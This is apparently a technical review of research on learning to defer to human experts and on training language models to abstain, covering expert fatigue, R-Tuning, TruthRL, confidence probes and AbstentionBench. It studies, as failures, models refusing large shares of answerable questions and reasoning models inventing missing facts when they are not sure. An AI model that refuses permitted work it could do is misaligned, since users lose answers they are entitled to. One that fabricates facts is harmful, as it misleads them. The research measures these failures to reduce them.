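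A learned pattern of fatigue may fail to generalise. Mou and colleagues tested this by lowering the expert's accuracy by a further 15 points for five steps, at different places in the sequence. During these dips, the history-aware rule's advantage over the fixed rule fell from 3.3 points to 2.4 for the first worker, from 2.2 to 0.7 for the second and from 0.9 to 0.15 for the third. Recent results helped more during the dips, adding 0.2 to 0.6 points, but made up for only part of the loss.

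Adapting to changes in the expert's accuracy helps only if it crosses the classifier's. If the classifier is right 90% of the time and the expert's accuracy falls from 99% to 95%, the best decision is still to defer. The second main experiment used CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays labelled for 14 findings. Mou and colleagues took the daily and weekly pattern of fatigue from a study of radiology residents and scaled it to the accuracy of real radiologists, which ranged from about 70% to 89% depending on the reader and the finding. This drift was too small to change the deferral decisions, so they amplified it until the simulated expert's accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%.

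With the amplified drift, the history-aware rule raised the average AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with the finding gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The paper presents the simulation as a stress test, not an estimate of how real radiologists perform. The result shows that the rule can follow large swings in radiologists' performance, but a hospital with ordinary levels of fatigue might gain very little from it.

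### An expert who recovers unseen

The system gets feedback on the expert only from the cases it defers to her. This is the reverse of the problem that arises when people review only withheld cases, which leaves the answered cases without labels. Suppose the system detects one afternoon that the expert's accuracy has fallen to 85% and stops deferring to her. The next morning she is back at 94%, but the system can't detect the recovery because it gets no new results from her. It keeps answering these cases itself, and is 4 points less accurate on them than she would be, for as long as this continues. Mou and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that the system could occasionally defer just to gather feedback.

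If 100 such cases arrive each day and the system defers 5 of them at random, this lowers accuracy by only a quarter of a point while the expert is at 85%. But it takes nearly 80 verified answers, or about 16 days of deferrals, to reliably distinguish 94% accuracy from 85%. Occasional deferral can therefore detect a lasting change, such as a new radiologist settling in, but not fatigue that comes and goes within a day, for which the system has to rely on a learned daily pattern.

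*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) builds exploration into the method. For each case, the system receives the input and a list of available experts, then either picks a label or consults one expert. The only feedback is whether that choice was right. A linear formula scores each label and each available expert, and the system usually takes the option with the highest score. With a small probability, it picks at random instead. It weights the feedback on each choice by the inverse of that choice's probability, so that rarely tried options still count fully on average.

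In the main theorem, the probability of a random pick at case $t$ is $t^{-1/3}$, capped at one half. That is 10% at the 1,000th case and 1% at the millionth. The random picks include labels as well as experts, so a hospital that followed the method literally would sometimes give a patient a random diagnosis. Picking randomly only among experts would be safer, but the theorem doesn't cover that version.

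The theorem limits regret, the system's total loss beyond that of the best fixed linear rule chosen with hindsight. Over $T$ cases, expected regret grows at most in proportion to $T^{2/3}$, so the bound on average excess loss per case shrinks as $T^{-1/3}$, and reducing it tenfold takes 1,000 times as many cases. The experts' reliability may change over time, but the proof compares the system with one fixed rule and assumes, in effect, that such a rule can be the best choice throughout. A fixed rule can adjust to an expert's fatigue only if the inputs include something that predicts it, such as the time of day.

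Dang and colleagues also prove a better rate, $\sqrt T$, when nearly all of the score on every case belongs to one option. That option can't be an expert, because by their definition the labels' scores add up to one and no expert's score can exceed one, so an expert never holds more than half of the total. The better rate therefore applies only when one label is almost certain and every available expert is almost always wrong or too expensive, in which case there is no reason to defer.

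The method was tested on 100,000 news stories in four categories. Each of three simulated experts was always right on two categories and guessed on the other two. The experts' areas of expertise and availability gradually changed during the test. The system's accuracy kept rising during these changes, and the experts it consulted were usually right.

Another test simulated three experts by pooling human labels for CIFAR-10 images and adding errors. The experts' abilities and availability didn't change. The system reached 65.2% accuracy, compared with 61.5% for a baseline that consulted a random expert whenever the classifier's confidence was below 50%. But the reported shares of deferred images add up to about 95% for the system and 55% for the baseline, so the higher accuracy required far more of the experts' time.

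### New experts and changed behaviour

When a system moves to another hospital, the experts change as well as the patients. Charusaie and colleagues use this as their motivating example, and suggest that each radiologist could read a few rounds of chosen cases before the system starts deferring to them. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor and colleagues, 2024) instead uses meta-learning, which trains a model on many experts so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) addresses the same problem when there are few recorded decisions to learn from.

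Adapting quickly to a new expert depends on that expert resembling the earlier ones. If most radiologists in the training group struggle with the same kinds of scan, 20 decisions may be enough to tell whether a new radiologist is generally stronger or weaker. But they would show little about a radiologist with an unusual weakness, because few or none of those 20 scans may be of the kind she gets wrong.

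These results don't show whether deferral works with practising clinicians. Mou and colleagues say that their method needs validation with real clinicians or moderators before anyone uses it for high-stakes decisions. Even their replay used answers that the workers had given before the deferral system existed, when they labelled every image in the sequence.

Deferral could change how experts work. A radiologist who used to read 50 ordinary scans a day might now read 20 difficult ones. She could tire less because there are fewer scans, or more because none are easy. In Mou and colleagues' simulations, the expert's accuracy depends only on the position in the sequence, so an expert who receives 10 of the 50 images tires as much as one who receives them all. If accuracy depends on workload in practice, changing the abstention rule changes the expert's accuracy, and decisions recorded under the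 old rule no longer show how she will perform under the new one.

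## Do language models that learn to abstain do so on new kinds of question?

One way to make a language model abstain is to withhold every answer whose confidence score is below a threshold, leaving the model unchanged. The other is to fine-tune the model, training it further on chosen examples so that it replies "I don't know" by itself. What a fine-tuned model learns about its likely mistakes carries over to new subjects to some extent. There is weaker evidence that it carries over to new reasons to abstain, such as a question that leaves out a necessary fact.

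### Turning a model's mistakes into labels

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, described a method that many later researchers adopted:

1. Ask the model every question in a labelled training set.
2. Sort the questions by whether the model's answer was right.
3. Fine-tune the model on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model was right and "I am unsure" where it was wrong.

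A variant replaces the answers in the second group with phrases such as "It is not known". Like FAN's surrogates, the fine-tuned model learns to imitate decisions that depended on the true labels.

When a model guesses correctly, the question is labelled "sure" even though the model doesn't know the answer. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. It gets another 15% right by luck, so 27% of the questions labelled "sure" (15/55) are ones it doesn't know. The smallest model that Zhang, Diao and colleagues tested, OpenLLaMA-3B, was right on only 21% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. That is no better than guessing, so its "sure" labels nearly all marked lucky guesses. After fine-tuning with the variant, it answered 6% of the questions in familiar subjects and got 22% of those right.

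The labels also record only what one model could answer when they were made. The main version of R-Tuning puts the correct answer to a question and the words "I am unsure" in the same training example, so if the model learns the answer, the label is out of date. The next release of the model also needs new labels. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies the method to models that look up documents before answering. Whether such a system can answer a question depends partly on the documents, so changing them could also make the labels wrong.

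Zhang, Diao and colleagues tried a version that labels questions as uncertain without using the correct answers. They asked the model each question ten times and marked the half of the questions with the most varied answers as uncertain. Because they always marked half, a model that could answer 90% of the questions correctly would still be trained to express uncertainty about many of those.

Reinforcement learning avoids old labels by scoring the answers that the model gives during training. TruthRL, a method from 2026, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a chosen reward $r$ for "I don't know". If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is $2p-1$, so the model should abstain when

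$$p < \frac{1+r}{2}.$$

This is Chow's rule with a penalty of $(1-r)/2$ for abstaining. The model should answer only when its chance of being right is at least 25% if $r=-0.5$, or at least 75% if $r=0.5$.

### Better answers or better abstentions?

A fine-tuned model may make fewer errors because it has learned when to abstain or because it has learned more answers. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these effects by comparing methods at the same coverage. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions from Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, which the models had to answer from memory.

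Let $r_0$ be the error rate of the original model and $c$ the coverage. The selective risk is then

$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

$G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of the original model's errors that the new method corrects, as a share of the answered questions. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of the withheld questions that the original model got wrong. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, their percentages come to the following per 1,000 questions:

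| | TruthRL | Threshold on the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions withheld | 273 | 273 |
| Of these, original model was wrong on | 235 | 237 |
| Original model's errors not withheld | 163 | 161 |
| Net errors corrected by training | 45 | 0 |
| Wrong answers given | 118 | 161 |
| Selective risk | 16.2% | 22.1% |

The threshold in this table uses semantic entropy, which measures how much ten sampled answers to the same question differ in meaning. It was slightly better than TruthRL at identifying which questions to leave unanswered. TruthRL had the lower risk only because it gave better answers.

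The result depends on a good confidence score. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset, the original model was wrong on 84% of the questions that TruthRL abstained on. When abstention was instead decided by a threshold on a confidence score, the original model was wrong on 59% of the abstained questions using the average probability of the answer's words, 75% using the model's own judgment of whether its answer was true, and 85% using semantic entropy.

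This way of splitting the risk has a weakness, because it scores every withheld question by the original model's answer. If training teaches the model an answer and the model still abstains, the measure counts the abstention as a good one. A more direct test is to apply a confidence threshold to an equally well-trained model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained the same original models only to answer correctly, with no reward for abstaining, and then withheld the least confident answers. The table gives the average selective risk, with each row at the coverage of the abstention-trained model.

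| Abstention training method | Trained to abstain | Threshold, original model | Threshold, model trained for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL ($r=0$) | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

UCPO is a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the value of abstaining during training. Both threshold columns use a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the network's internal activations whether an answer is right. R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a threshold on the original model, which had no extra training.

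The comparison with TruthRL is closer. Across three values of $r$, the accuracy-trained model with a threshold had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 percentage points lower on average across all 27. That average advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, where the difference was 5 points. On the other two models, TruthRL's risk was 0.3 points lower. So TruthRL's abstention training had no clear advantage over accuracy training with a threshold. Feng, Ahmed and colleagues found something similar for image classifiers with trained abstention outputs.

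One practical advantage of the threshold is that the developer can change the coverage without retraining. TruthRL's coverage should depend strongly on $r$, but it varied by less than 5 points in eight of the nine combinations. With Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, for example, it was 74% at $r=-0.5$ and 73% at both 0 and 0.5. In the ninth combination, the model answered the most questions when the reward for abstaining was highest.

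The probe is also trained on labels that describe one version of the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues refitted it after the accuracy training, and its rankings stayed about as good as before. Scores that they didn't refit often became worse on Llama. Refitting a small classifier takes much less compute than fine-tuning a language model again, but someone still has to grade the new model's answers.

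Each system was trained and tested on questions from the same dataset, so the results compare the methods only on familiar kinds of question.

### Questions on new subjects

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, ran an early test of confidence scores on new data. They trained a network on SQuAD, then trained a calibrator to predict whether the network's answer was right. The calibrator's only inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the network's five highest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from a second dataset. Half of the test questions came from SQuAD and half from a third dataset that was not used to train the network or the calibrator.

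| Method | Answered at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 48.2% |
| Plain confidence, network also trained on the second dataset | 51.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the second dataset | 56.1% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% |

These are averages over all 20 ways to choose the second and third datasets from a group of five. Plain confidence failed because it was too high on unfamiliar questions compared with familiar ones. The calibrator corrected part of this. The second dataset helped even though its questions differed from those in the test, but it contributed only 2.4 of the 7.9 points gained. Most of the rest came from having a calibrator at all. Averaging 30 runs of the network, each with random parts switched off, reached 57.5% without a calibrator but took 30 times as much computing.

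Kamath and colleagues used the test labels to find the 80% point. A threshold chosen in advance could have missed it, as some of *SHIFT-JEV*'s thresholds missed their targets on new shifts.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues tested fine-tuned abstention on new subjects by training on half of the subjects in a dataset and testing on both halves. The ParaRel dataset consists of short factual questions, such as which country a person is a citizen of. The results below are for LLaMA-13B with the variant that replaces answers. The last two columns were calculated for this report from the paper's figures.

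| Test questions | Answered | Original model's accuracy on answered questions | Its accuracy on refused questions | Refused, of those it got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, familiar subjects | 44% | 79% | 12% | 17% |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 30% | 69% | 20% | 40% |
| MMLU, familiar subjects | 43% | 56% | 31% | 43% |
| MMLU, new subjects | 48% | 63% | 34% | 37% |

In every row, the original model was far more accurate on the questions that the fine-tuned model answered, so the learned abstention carried over to new subjects. On ParaRel, however, the fine-tuned model refused far too many questions in new subjects. It refused 40% of those that the original model had got right, compared with 17% in familiar subjects. The two smaller models showed the same pattern. The refusal rate on such questions did not rise in this way on MMLU, although some of the original model's right answers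 there were guesses.

They also trained on five datasets together and tested on a sixth, HaluEval, where R-Tuning had a higher average precision than ordinary fine-tuning. They concluded that refusing is a "meta-skill" that doesn't depend on the task. But average precision rises both when a model ranks its right answers above its wrong ones and when it gets more answers right, so it doesn't separate the two effects that Zhang, Wang and colleagues later distinguished. When they trained on only one dataset, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning on new subjects in four of six comparisons and lost in two.

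A probe can also transfer between datasets. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained one to predict, after each word or part of a word a model writes, whether the model's final answer will be right. The system stops when the predicted probability falls too low, which also saves the computation needed to finish a bad solution. They tested two models on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (OlympiadBench). One of the models, Phi-3, solved only 16% of the competition problems. When the probe withheld 90% of Phi-3's answers, 64% of the rest were right, compared with 34% for the best alternative method.

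A probe trained on school problems did almost as well on competition problems as one trained on competition problems. Transfer in the other direction worked slightly less well, but both transferred probes still beat all the alternatives. One alternative, a model fine-tuned to signal when to abstain, often did no better than answering everything. That comparison favours the probe, because the fine-tuned model had to decide whether to abstain before the solution began or soon afterwards.

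The shift was also fairly small, from one kind of mathematics to another. Even so, a good probe with a fixed threshold will abstain at different rates on these datasets, because Phi-3 solves 87% of the school problems. On held-out problems, the abstention rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average.

Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested a system that checks scientific claims without training on the new task. It splits each claim into conditions and compares every condition with sentences from the evidence, using a model trained on general text rather than on either test dataset, SciFact or PubMedQA. The researchers used the same cut-offs for "supported" and "contradicted" on both datasets. Withholding the least confident conclusions substantially lowered the error rate at moderate coverage, with little difference between the six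 language models tested.

They varied the threshold for abstaining to show the trade-off between risk and coverage, so it was not fixed in the same way. Oddly, their confidence score takes the strongest result among the essential conditions, although a claim needs all of them. If the evidence is overwhelming for one condition and barely sufficient for another, the system reports high confidence in the whole claim.

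### Questions that have no answer

All of these methods are meant to predict the model's mistakes. Kamath and colleagues distinguish this from recognising questions that nobody could answer from the information given. If someone asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, any model, however good, should ask for the dog's weight.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. The questions have no known answer, contain a false premise, ask for an opinion, depend on recent events, leave out necessary facts or don't make clear what the user wants. The paper measures recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstained or pointed out the problem. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Larger versions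 of the Llama model did hardly any better than smaller ones.

The 20 models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these figures don't show how often current models abstain. Comparisons between versions of the same model still show what a particular kind of training did.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested a Llama model after successive training stages of a project called Tülu 3. Recall rose for most kinds of question during the first two stages, in which the model learned from example responses and from people's preferences. But it fell for questions with missing facts, most sharply in the first stage. The researchers suggest that the training examples may have included few such questions. If so, learning to abstain on other kinds of question didn't teach the model to abstain on these.

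Training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models had on average 24% lower abstention recall than the models they were made from. Recall fell even in mathematics, where Kirichenko and colleagues made problems unanswerable by deleting the facts that came before the question. The models often invented the missing facts.

The reward probably explains part of this. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected reward (0.01) than abstaining (0). The training problems also all have answers, so trying to answer every one is never a mistake in training.

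Letting one of these models reason at greater length made it more accurate, but its recall stayed the same on one dataset and fell on another. Its written reasoning often included doubts that were missing from its final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models have internal signs of whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain. This suggests that the models already have some of the information needed for a better abstention rule. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested only questions with known answers, so their results don't show whether a confidence threshold would use that information.

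LLaMA-7B, trained with the variant of R-Tuning that replaces answers, refused at least 97% of unanswerable questions in all three test sets, although its training labels came only from ordinary questions. But it also refused 72% of ParaRel questions and 87% of MMLU questions on new subjects, so its high refusal rate on unanswerable questions may reflect a general tendency to refuse.

### Which failures are failures of generalisation?

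A language model abstains badly if it answers unanswerable questions, refuses answerable ones, or changes its decision when a question is reworded. To tell whether the problem is generalisation, a developer has to compare how well the model abstains on new kinds of question and on the kinds used in training.

A model fails to generalise if it abstains on the kinds of unanswerable question in its training data but answers other kinds. If its training data had no unanswerable questions, as in most training for reasoning, it never learned a rule for abstaining that it could generalise. If it answers even the unanswerable questions it was trained on, the training failed. Adding more kinds of unanswerable question to the training data would help in the first two cases but not necessarily in the third.

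LLaMA-13B's refusals on ParaRel clearly failed to generalise, because the share of questions it wrongly refused more than doubled on new subjects. TruthRL's narrow range of coverage is a different problem, since it appeared on the datasets the models had trained on. A developer who measures only wrong answers will miss both problems, because additional refusals can reduce the number of wrong answers.

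Abdaljalil and colleagues cite earlier work which found that abstention on science questions changes with the wording of the prompt. If a model abstains on only one of two prompts that ask for the same thing, it has failed to generalise across wordings, even on a familiar subject. An instruction to be more careful is different, because it is supposed to change the decision. Kirichenko and colleagues found that recall rose when the system prompt (instructions the model receives before the user's question) described when the model shouldn't answer. Precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, didn't fall significantly.

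A developer can check whether wording alone affects abstention by rewording held-out questions without changing their meaning and counting how often the model switches between answering and abstaining. The test is also worth running on a confidence threshold, because new wording can move an answer's score across it.
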